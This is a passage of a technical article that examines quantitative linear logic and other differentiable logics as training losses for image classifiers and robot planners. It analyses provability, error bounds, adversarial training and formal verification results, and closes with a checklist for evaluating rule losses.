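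A loss of 0.3 therefore means a provability of 0.741, and a loss of 0.2 means 0.819. A drop of 0.1 from any starting loss multiplies the provability by 1.105. Applying the same conversion to the average loss over many images gives the geometric mean of their provabilities.

Provability exceeds 1 whenever the loss is negative, so it isn't always a probability. It is one for cross-entropy, the most familiar loss. At p = 1, cross-entropy is the loss for the rule that the true class must score at least as high as every class, so the rule's provability is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. Capucci and colleagues give another case in which QLL reproduces probability theory. If each face of a fair die has the truth value 1/6, then at p = 1, "2 or 4 or 6" leads to "4 or 6" with provability (2/6)/(3/6), or 2/3, which is the probability of rolling more than 3 given that the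 roll is even.

The provability depends on the sharpness p and the scale of the network's outputs. In the example above, raising p to 10 lowers the provability from 0.686 to 0.607. Doubling both outputs then lowers it to 0.368, although the network still predicts the same two faces. Provabilities from two networks can be compared only if the networks' outputs have similar scales.

Capucci and colleagues conclude that the theorem justifies minimising the loss to improve satisfaction. But they define the degree of satisfaction as exp(−L), so it always rises as the loss falls. The theorem adds that this degree obeys a system of proof, with fixed rules for combining and chaining statements. It doesn't establish that a network with a lower loss breaks the rule less often.

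The theorem also requires a number for every basic statement. Without those numbers, some laws that hold for all finite scores have provability 0, including one that distributes QLL's addition over its soft "and". Labels need special treatment because a wrong class has the truth value 0. Capucci and colleagues add a rule to the system to handle zeros and infinities, and they call the rule's logical status their most pressing puzzle.

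### Two thresholds for truth

Even with degrees of satisfaction, we still have to decide which degrees count as true. Capucci and colleagues consider two thresholds: "above 0", which corresponds to a loss less than infinity, and "at least 1", which corresponds to a loss of at most 0.

For the laws of logic, it is meaningful to test whether provability is above 0. A theorem shows that a line has positive provability in QLL, at any p, exactly when it can be proved in a version of ordinary linear logic with slightly more permissive rules. For example, "A or A leads to A" passes the test with a provability of 1/2, while "A leads to B" fails with 0 if A and B are unrelated.

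For a trained network, the same test rules out almost nothing. The network's outputs are finite, so their exponentials are positive, and every rule built from them passes, as does its negation. The paper nonetheless uses this threshold to derive a traditional yes-or-no notion of satisfaction at finite p. Under that notion, a network satisfies the rule against predicting two opposite faces even when it predicts both.

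The useful threshold is 1, but it matches the logic only in the exact limit. In that limit, ordinary linear logic proves a line if and only if its provability is at least 1, and a network satisfies a rule if and only if the exact loss is at most 0. At finite p, the valid law "A or A leads to A" has a provability below 1, and an "or" of two alternatives that both narrowly fail can have a provability above 1.

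| Threshold | Condition on the loss | Finite p | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provability above 0 | finite | every rule on finite outputs passes | every rule on finite outputs passes |
| Provability at least 1 | at most 0 | can be wrong in both directions | correct |

With cross-entropy, provability and the rule itself can differ widely. Suppose there are ten classes and p = 1. In one network the true class leads each of the other nine by 2. In another it trails one class by 0.1 and leads the other eight by 10.

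| True class | Rule | Loss | Provability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads all nine by 2 | holds | 0.797 | 0.451 |
| Trails one by 0.1, leads eight by 10 | fails | 0.745 | 0.475 |

The network that breaks the rule has the lower loss. Both provabilities are correct under the theorem's definition, but ranking the networks by provability reverses the order the rule would give. Neither network could reach a provability of 1, because the clause that compares the true class with itself is constant.

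Capucci and colleagues point out that adequacy holds at every p, including infinity, so an engineer can train with the soft loss and evaluate with the exact one. Only the exact evaluation has the right threshold for a yes-or-no answer.

### Bounds from the loss to the rule

Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they prove no rigorous bounds linking the loss at test time to the exact rule. They say such bounds would be very valuable because verification takes far more computation than training. For a single input, however, the elementary error bound already provides such bounds.

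The full die rule requires exactly one face from each of the three opposite pairs. It is an "and" of six clauses, each an "or" of two terms. Its soft score is therefore at most (log 2)/p above the exact score and at most (log 6)/p below it. These bounds give two cut-offs for the soft loss, with the corresponding provabilities in brackets.

| p | Rule certainly holds | Rule certainly fails |
|---|---|---|
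| 1 | loss at most −0.693 (2 or more) | loss above 1.792 (below 0.167) |
| 5 | loss at most −0.139 (1.149 or more) | loss above 0.358 (below 0.699) |
| 10 | loss at most −0.069 (1.072 or more) | loss above 0.179 (below 0.836) |

Between the cut-offs, the soft loss doesn't settle the matter.

An average over many images is harder to interpret. If nine images have a loss of 0.5 and a tenth has −10, the average is −0.55, although at p = 10 the rule fails on nine of the ten. Because cross-entropy is never negative, its average does limit the fraction of images on which the rule can fail. When another class has a higher probability than the true one, the true class has a probability below 1/2 and the loss is above log 2. An average cross-entropy of 0.1 therefore means the rule fails on at most 0.1/0.693, or 14%, of the images.

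### All inputs in a region

These bounds and the adequacy theorem apply to one input at a time, but engineers usually want a rule that covers every image near a given photograph. The search for a bad input happens outside the logic, so the theorem gives the loss a logical meaning only at the image the search finds.

QLL can express "for all" over a finite set, such as "for all ten classes", because this is just a long "and". It can't express "for all perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel", which ranges over infinitely many images. Extending log-sum-exp directly to such a region doesn't work, because every additional image lowers the score. At p = 10, a million nearly identical images would lower it by about 1.38, and this reduction grows without limit as the number of images rises.

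Power means avoid this, because they average instead of summing. *A Second Taste of Quantitative Logic* (Capucci, 2025) proposes them as the counterpart of "for all" and "there exists", and sketches a semantics for a QLL that includes them. *Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq* describes a project to formalise this approach, which depends on a large body of measure theory. Capucci and colleagues (2026) still list the extension as future work. They want each variable to have its own sharpness, so that one formula could combine an exact "for all" over a region with a softer one over the training data.

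In terms of scores, a power mean is log-mean-exp, and its weakness with isolated bad clauses is serious here. Suppose a rule scores 1 everywhere in a region except for one millionth of its volume, where it scores −1. At p = 10, the log-mean-exp "for all" gives

−(1/10) log( 0.000001·exp(10) + 0.999999·exp(−10) ) ≈ 0.38.

The soft score is clearly positive even though the rule fails. Volumes in image space are far smaller than this. For an image of 784 pixels, a box half as wide as the region in every direction fills only 2^(−784) of the region. If the rule fails only in that box, the soft score can exceed the true minimum by as much as (784·log 2)/p, which is about 54 at p = 10.

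Flinkow and colleagues suggest that bounds that go from the loss to the rule require a version of QLL with such quantifiers. A soft quantifier would give the loss over a region a meaning in terms of provability, but this calculation shows that the sign of that loss couldn't prove the rule by itself. A proof also needs a limit on how much the score can vary within the region. If the exact score at every image in the region is within R of its value at the photograph, and smoothing can raise the soft score by at most U, then a soft score of at least U + R at the photograph proves the rule for the whole region. U follows from the rule and p, but R depends on the trained network, and neither QLL paper shows how to bound it.

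## Training, attacking and verifying networks with soft connectives

Experiments with classifiers most often use the rule that the true class must have the highest output. If "and" is log-sum-exp and p = 1, the rule's loss is cross-entropy. The short derivation of this result also covers other values of p.

### Cross-entropy as a soft rule

Suppose a network returns outputs y_1 to y_n for n classes, and c is the true class. The rule is an "and" of the comparisons y_c ≥ y_j, one for every class j, and each clause scores y_c − y_j. The negated log-sum-exp "and" of these scores is

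loss = (1/p) log Σ exp(−p·(y_c − y_j)).

Every term contains the factor exp(−p·y_c). Taking it out of the sum gives

loss = (1/p) log Σ exp(p·y_j) − y_c.

At p = 1, the loss equals −log( exp(y_c) / Σ exp(y_j) ). The fraction is the probability that a softmax layer assigns to the true class, so the loss is the cross-entropy. At any other p, the loss is 1/p times the cross-entropy of the scaled outputs p·y_j.

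The sum runs over all classes, including c itself. Comparing c with itself contributes exp(0) = 1, and every rival adds something positive, so the loss stays above 0 at any finite p, however far the true class leads. But a loss of at most (log 2)/p still proves that the rule holds for that input, just as a cross-entropy of at most log 2 does at p = 1. At p = 5 the threshold is 0.139.

To see what the trivial comparison does to training, let R be the loss without it. The full loss is

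(1/p) log( 1 + exp(p·R) ),

a function known as softplus, which is a smooth version of max(0, R). If the true class leads nine rivals by 2 at p = 5, R is −1.56 and the full loss is 0.00008. The trivial comparison therefore works as a soft cut-off that almost stops rewarding a wider margin.

The training objective includes this loss, evaluated at the worst input that a search can find near each image. At p = 1, the objective is the cross-entropy on the original image plus λ times the cross-entropy on the altered one. This is ordinary adversarial training, a standard way to make classifiers robust. Because p multiplies the outputs in the second term only, the network can't cancel a change in p by rescaling its outputs. With a higher p, the second term shrinks sooner as the correct class's lead grows. With the same lead of 2, the rivals share 55% of the gradient weight at p = 1, but almost none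 at p = 5.

### Small networks and an exhaustive verifier

Flinkow and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of logic-based training losses so far. They trained networks with QLL, DL2, four fuzzy logics and the connective of Varnai and Dimarogonas, then checked the networks with a formal verifier.

They used three sets of images, all 28 by 28 pixels. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains clothes, shoes and bags. Each has ten classes, 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For the third set, they rolled dice, photographed them and labelled the visible faces by hand, which gave 272 training images and 68 test images.

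The networks are tiny because verification becomes much harder as networks grow. Each has two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, followed by a fully connected layer and an output layer. Flinkow and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. To find bad inputs, they used AutoPGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, with 20 steps and 2 restarts on digits and clothes, and 30 steps and 3 restarts on dice. These settings were the same for every logic, as was the 0.5 ratio between the rule gradient and the prediction gradient. Results are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations given after ±. The baseline networks were trained on the original images, with no rule and no search for bad inputs.

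Flinkow and colleagues did the final check with Marabou, a verifier that receives the exact rule through Vehicle. The networks are built from ReLU units, which either pass their input on or return 0. Within any one combination of unit states the network is linear, so searching it for a violation is manageable. Marabou rules out whole groups of combinations at a time, and if it rules out all of them, the rule holds for every image in the neighbourhood. The number of combinations doubles with each unit, so the researchers limited verification to 30 seconds per image and checked a fixed random subset of the test images. Verification still took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

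### Why attacks miss violations

Attack-tested satisfaction is the share of test images around which a search finds no violation. Verified satisfaction is the share around which the verifier proves that none exists. On the same images, verified satisfaction can never be higher than attack-tested satisfaction, and it is often far lower.

The results for the Fashion-MNIST baseline depend heavily on how the rule is checked. The rule keeps clothing apart from footwear, and ε, the largest permitted change to a pixel, is 0.1. When Flinkow and colleagues altered images at random, 99.9% of the altered images obeyed the rule. An attack failed to break the rule for 35.8% of the test images, and Marabou verified it for 19.0%.

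An attack follows a gradient for a limited number of steps, so it can stop before it reaches a violation. Its success also depends on the loss that supplies the gradient. DL2's loss is flat where an image obeys the rule, so an attack that starts there has no gradient to follow. Fuzzy comparisons have a similar flaw. Flinkow and colleagues therefore attacked each network twice, first with the loss of its own logic and then with QLL's loss. The table gives the results in percent for the highest-output rule on MNIST, with ε = 0.2. QLL and the Varnai–Dimarogonas connective both had a sharpness of 5.

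| Training | Accuracy | Unbroken by own attack | Unbroken by QLL attack | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.6 ± 0.4 | – | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 70.4 ± 34.0 | 23.1 ± 20.3 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 ± 32.8 |
| Gödel | 97.5 ± 0.4 | 94.7 ± 1.6 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 ± 0.3 | 92.3 ± 5.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
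| Product | 97.6 ± 0.4 | 94.3 ± 3.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
| Yager | 97.5 ± 0.6 | 93.3 ± 2.7 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas | 97.7 ± 0.5 | 68.5 ± 34.9 | 8.2 ± 3.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.0 ± 6.2 |
| QLL | 96.1 ± 0.8 | 67.7 ± 4.0 | 67.8 ± 4.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 |

The networks are the same in both columns, and only the attacker's loss differs. The Gödel networks look the safest under their own attack but are almost defenceless against the other. Comparing the logics by their own attacks would rank QLL last.

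A weak search also harms training, because the search supplies the training inputs. If it barely moves from the original image, the network trains on easy cases. A low verified rate can therefore result from a weak search as well as from how the connectives divide the gradient. Training a network with each logic on bad inputs from one shared attack would separate the two causes, but Flinkow and colleagues didn't run that experiment. The search in their DL2 runs may also have been weaker than DL2's designers intended, because it raised the loss of the rule instead of lowering the loss of the negated rule.

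The undecided images widen the gap further, since they count as unverified even if they obey the rule.

### The highest-output rule

On MNIST, the true satisfaction rate for QLL is between the 46.0% that Marabou proved and the about 68% that survived the attack. For DL2, it is between about 10% and 23%. These ranges are approximate because Marabou checked only a subset of the images, but they don't overlap.

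With five seeds, a standard deviation of 23.2 leaves an uncertainty of about 10 points in QLL's average, and the uncertainty in DL2's is similar. The 36-point difference between them is roughly two and a half times its own uncertainty, so it is probably real, but its size is poorly known. DL2's standard deviation is twice its mean, which suggests that one of its five networks accounts for most of its average. When Marabou checked half the radius, QLL reached 88.2 ± 2.7% and DL2 38.6 ± 40.9%. On Fashion-MNIST at the full radius, QLL reached 23.2 ± 9.6%, while the baseline, DL2 and the Varnai–Dimarogonas connective stayed at 0.

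QLL's gain on MNIST lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, which is modest for this much robustness. But for this rule, training with QLL is adversarial training with the outputs multiplied by 5. The study didn't compare it with adversarial training using plain cross-entropy, which is QLL at p = 1, on this rule. The 46% result is therefore evidence for adversarial training over the other losses, but not evidence that interpreting cross-entropy as logic improves on adversarial training.

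The gap to the Varnai–Dimarogonas connective may have another cause. That connective returns exactly 0 whenever its lowest clause is 0, so the trivial comparison would leave it without a gradient as soon as the rule holds. Flinkow and colleagues removed the comparison for that logic but kept it for QLL, so only QLL trained with the soft cut-off. Training QLL without the comparison would show how much the comparison contributes to the gap.

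### Clothing and footwear

The clothing/footwear rule avoids that problem. If the image shows one of five kinds of clothing, its class must score at least as high as each of the three footwear classes, and the reverse applies to footwear. The rule never compares a class with itself, so networks train with the same clauses and the same unbounded scale under both logics.

The table gives percentages for ε = 0.1. The disproved column is what remains after subtracting the verified and undecided images from 100.

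| Training | Accuracy | Verified | Undecided | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.4 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 1.8 ± 2.5 | 79.2 |
| DL2 | 86.9 ± 0.8 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 ± 11.8 | 32.4 |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas, 1 | 87.0 ± 0.7 | 28.4 ± 16.0 | 34.4 ± 10.5 | 37.2 |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas, 2 | 87.0 ± 0.7 | 27.2 ± 15.0 | 35.4 ± 10.7 | 37.4 |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas, 5 | 87.2 ± 0.5 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 35.0 ± 5.5 | 39.2 |
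| Varnai–Dimarogonas, 10 | 87.1 ± 0.8 | 26.6 ± 11.7 | 34.8 ± 7.2 | 38.6 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 84.4 ± 1.2 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 2.0 ± 2.4 | 0.6 |
| QLL, p = 2 | 84.9 ± 1.3 | 90.4 ± 12.6 | 8.2 ± 11.7 | 1.4 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 85.2 ± 1.7 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 ± 11.7 | 0.8 |
| QLL, p = 10 | 85.3 ± 1.0 | 88.0 ± 11.4 | 10.4 ± 9.8 | 1.6 |

The baseline probably scores 19.0% with no spread because trousers and bags, which make up a fifth of the full test set, belong to neither group and so satisfy the rule automatically. If they make up 19% of the verified subset, the baseline satisfies the rule on none of the images to which it applies. DL2's 31.0% then falls to about 15% of those images, while QLL's 97.4% barely changes.

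This is the best evidence in the study that the connective itself matters, because the difference is about 60 points or more at every setting. But the quality of the search may explain part of the difference. At every sharpness, the Varnai–Dimarogonas networks withstood their own attack on 99.8% of the images, but QLL's attack made them break the rule on more than 40%. QLL's attack therefore gave its networks harder examples to learn from. Training with QLL lowers accuracy by 2 to 3 points, compared with less than half a point for the Varnai–Dimarogonas connective.

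QLL had its highest verified rate, 97.4%, at the softest setting, compared with 87–88% at the three sharper settings. Sharpness barely affected how often Marabou disproved the rule, which stayed between 0.6% and 1.6%. Nearly all of the drop in the verified rate came from images that Marabou couldn't decide in 30 seconds. Low sharpness may have made the networks easier to verify without making them follow the rule much more often. The three sharper settings had spreads of about 12 points, so the order among them isn't meaningful.

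### A rule with no connectives

Another rule, which has no "and" or "or", requires only that the output for the true class, y_c, be at least a fixed number δ throughout the neighbourhood of the image. QLL and the Varnai–Dimarogonas logic then have the same loss, δ − y_c, which keeps falling as y_c rises above δ. DL2 uses max(0, δ − y_c), which stays at 0 once y_c reaches δ.

| Data | Baseline | DL2 | Varnai–Dimarogonas | QLL |
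|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.7 | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.2, δ = 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.2 ± 9.3 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 99.0 ± 1.0 |

On MNIST, the unbounded scale alone raised verified satisfaction by 69 points. Part of QLL's advantage over DL2 on the other rules must therefore come from the scale of the scores, whatever the connectives add. All these networks stayed within a point of the baseline's accuracy.

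The rule is a weak test of robustness. Adding 10 to all ten outputs raises the true class's output by 10 without changing the prediction or the cross-entropy, so the 93.4% isn't evidence that the predictions became more stable. A loss that always rewards a larger margin can push a network towards raising all its outputs in this way, but DL2's cut-off removes the reward once the rule holds.

### Impossible dice

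QLL and the Varnai–Dimarogonas connective perform equally well on the rule that a network must never report two opposite faces together. The table gives verified satisfaction in percent, with ε = 4/255.

| Sharpness | QLL | Varnai–Dimarogonas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9 ± 3.9 | 82.4 ± 18.9 |
| 2 | 82.9 ± 7.2 | 73.8 ± 16.8 |
| 5 | 69.7 ± 17.4 | 73.5 ± 19.0 |
| 10 | 72.1 ± 11.9 | 71.5 ± 19.4 |

QLL's best setting beats the other's best by 0.5 points, equivalent to a third of one image out of 68. Averaged over the four settings, they score 75.7% and 75.3%. The baseline, DL2 and the fuzzy logics all score between 11.8% and 13.5%, so the large gap on this rule is between the two that use the unbounded scale and the rest. These networks' accuracy was between 82.9% and 84.4%, against 83.8% for the baseline, so they evidently didn't obey the rule by reporting no faces at all, which would also have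 satisfied it.

Requiring exactly one face from each opposite pair is much harder. QLL reached 14.7 ± 10.3%, the Varnai–Dimarogonas connective 10.6 ± 9.1% and the baseline 6.2 ± 6.2%. The difference between QLL and the baseline is about six images, and the spreads are too wide to draw a firm conclusion from it. Even a good attack can miss violations of this rule. QLL's attack broke the rule for about half of the images, whereas Marabou disproved it for 79%.

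Flinkow and colleagues conclude that QLL consistently beats every other logic on every type of task. Their results support this for the clothing/footwear rule and, with the reservations above, for the highest-output rule. On the other rules, QLL ties or leads by less than the noise.

### The missing run with exact connectives

The study doesn't include the most direct test of smoothing, which would replace log-sum-exp with exact minimum and maximum while keeping the same unbounded scores, attack and rule. It uses exact connectives only in Gödel logic, where truth values lie between 0 and 1 and a comparison's truth value is constant wherever the comparison is satisfied.

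The Gödel runs on the opposite-faces rule are even less informative. Their accuracy, verified rate and undecided rate match the baseline's to the last printed digit, including the standard deviations, as do those of the Łukasiewicz runs. On the rule without connectives, where two logics had the same loss, the same seeds gave identical results. So these two rule losses probably had no gradient at all on the dice, and the networks are probably copies of the baseline.

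Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of the scale from the effect of approximating minimum and maximum. They also find that the fuzzy logics perform similarly whether they use minimum and maximum, approximate them or do neither. The tests by Badreddine and colleagues, in which the exact maximum did much worse than a soft one, come closer to isolating the effect of the operator. But those tests concern "there exists" applied to logarithms of truth values, which can't exceed 0, and they involve no verifier.

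An older experiment favours the exact operators. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained a traffic-sign classifier on the rule that the total probability of each group of related signs must be either very high or very low. The network trained with Gödel logic satisfied the rule in 99.39% of cases, compared with 90.06% for Yager logic, 84.12% for DL2 and 22.15% for the baseline. Prediction accuracy fell sharply with every logic, from 56.73% to 34.76% with Gödel logic and to 28.00% with the worst of the others. These are single figures without spreads, and no verifier checked them, but they contradict any general claim that exact connectives can't train a network.

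*Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, a later poster by the same researchers (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan), tests a smooth logic on images of dice. The network trained with it verified on 66 of 66 images at ε = 16/255, with the same 91.3% accuracy as the baseline. Networks trained with DL2 and Gödel logic verified on 0 of 49 and 0 of 65. The test set had 69 images, so the totals apparently leave out those the verifier couldn't decide. The larger five-seed study is a safer guide to what to expect. It reached 83% at best, at a quarter of that radius, although its smooth logic differed in detail.

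None of these methods guarantees the result of training. An attack may not find the worst input, so the training loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and lowering it may not lower the worst-case loss. Certified training instead computes an upper bound on the loss over the whole neighbourhood and lowers that bound.

### Robots that learn by trial

Robotics researchers had compared soft and exact scores years earlier, mostly with learners that use no gradients. In the best known of these studies, by Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), a robot had to keep returning to two regions.

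Without guidance, Varnai and Dimarogonas's new connective led to a feasible plan less often than the exact score did. The failed runs settled on a schedule that required slightly more than the robot's top speed. A third score, based on arithmetic and geometric means, found feasible plans in 48% of the runs without guidance, 28% with weak guidance and 92% with strong guidance. Like the new connective, it rewards progress on any one of several tied clauses, so this property, shadow-lifting, is clearly not enough to make a good reward. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the third score rewards such progress too generously and that its jumps disrupt learning.

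Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, compared six scores on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach three regions during three time windows. An optimiser adjusted nine numbers that set the positions and durations of the arm's movements, and each trial took about 25 minutes. The optimiser was either Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one, or CMA-ES, which samples trials from a bell-shaped distribution that it keeps reshaping. The table gives the share of trials that met all three requirements and the number of the first trial to do so.

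| Score | Bayesian optimisation | First success | CMA-ES | First success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 12.71% | 75 | 1.67% | 58 |
| Log-sum-exp | 10.0% | 68 | 5.0% | 48 |
| Log-sum-exp "and", weighted-mean "or" | 29.9% | 33 | 3.51% | 32 |
| Arithmetic–geometric mean | 20.0% | 39 | 3.7% | 50 |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas | 27.41% | 51 | 6.67% | 29 |

With Bayesian optimisation, plain log-sum-exp did no better than the exact score, whereas two other soft scores more than doubled its success rate. The CMA-ES column has too few successes to rank the scores, since a standard experiment had 60 trials, so 1.67% is one success and 6.67% is four. Dhonthi and colleagues note that log-sum-exp needs its sharpness tuned for each problem, so a different setting could change its ranking. The comparison is useful as history, but it can't show how well the scores train a network by gradient descent.

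### Newer tests with gradients

Later work differentiates the score directly. Chevallier and colleagues used log-sum-exp to plan the path of a medical robot that must fetch medicine, wait five seconds at the cabinet and five at the bedside, and return to its dock without hitting furniture or speeding. The path started as straight lines through the furniture and met the requirements after 500 steps of the Adam optimiser. This shows that the gradients can be good enough to satisfy a fairly deep rule over 50 unevenly spaced samples. However, the example covers only one path and doesn't compare log-sum-exp with exact or alternative connectives.

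Kapoor and colleagues steered a diffusion model, which generates a robot's path by gradually removing noise from a random one. At each of 200 steps, they used the gradient of a rule's score to adjust the path towards satisfying that rule. Only 52.34% of the paths satisfied one rule and 62.50% the other, and they report no rate for the unguided model, so it is unclear how much the guidance helped. A program that uses such paths needs to check each one with the exact score and discard those that fail.

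Damera and colleagues found a more systematic problem in rules with "until". For example, a robot arm might have to stay out of a person's zone until it picks up a part. If it briefly enters the zone before the time window for the pick opens, every possible pick time has the same violation, so their scores tie. A log-sum-exp "or" over n pick times then adds as much as (log n)/p to the score, which can make it positive despite a shallow violation. When they required a simulated vehicle's plain log-sum-exp score to be high enough, the optimiser returned a path that broke the rule. With sparsemax, it returned one that satisfied the rule by the required margin.

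Replacing plain log-sum-exp with its one-way sound version corrects the sign, but long tasks dilute the gradient. Suppose k time steps violate a rule and N others are better by Δ. Log-sum-exp gives the violations a total weight of

k / (k + N·exp(−pΔ)).

A fixed worst-case error of ε requires p = log(k + N)/ε. The exponential then equals (k + N)^(−Δ/ε), which shrinks more slowly than N grows if Δ is smaller than ε. With k = 10, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the violations have 34% of the weight when there are 400 other steps and 5% when there are 40,000. Sparsemax gives the violations all the weight in both cases. In the arm simulation, the violating steps' share under sound log-sum-exp fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task lengthened from 10 to 80 seconds, while under sparsemax it stayed at 1.

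Damera and colleagues claim an immediate benefit only for solvers that rely on gradients alone. Their follow-up, *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation*, supports this with a solver that also uses second derivatives. Starting from the previous plan for a 200-step task, sparsemax and sound log-sum-exp both needed three updates, but sparsemax finished in 0.22 seconds, 18 times faster, so the gain came from computing derivatives faster. On a 400-step task, exploiting the zero weights cut the number of second-derivative products per update from 1,204 to 63.

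### A checklist for judging a rule loss

1. **Look for shortcuts.** Check whether a useless network could satisfy the rule, for instance by reporting no faces or by raising every output equally. Count the test images on which the rule demands nothing, and report results without them.
2. **List the clauses that the program actually evaluates.** A duplicate or a trivial comparison can change the gradient, and two logics need the same clauses for a fair comparison.
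3. **Relate the sharpness to the scores.** Multiply p by the typical gap between clause scores, and compute the error bound for the whole rule.
4. **Test the gradient on an image that obeys the rule.** If it is 0, the search for bad inputs can't start there, and training will see few violations.
5. **Attack every network with the same set of losses.** Count an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds, and use the exact score to decide whether one has.
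6. **Separate verified, disproved and undecided images.** State the verifier's time limit and the number of images. A change in the undecided share can look like a change in obedience.
7. **Include the baselines that could explain the gain.** These are adversarial training with ordinary cross-entropy, and exact minimum and maximum on the same scale with the same attack.
8. **Choose p on data that plays no part in the final test.** Picking the best of four settings by their test results favours the logic with the noisiest runs.
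9. **Report accuracy and spread beside satisfaction.** Use more than five seeds if the standard deviation is as large as the difference of interest.
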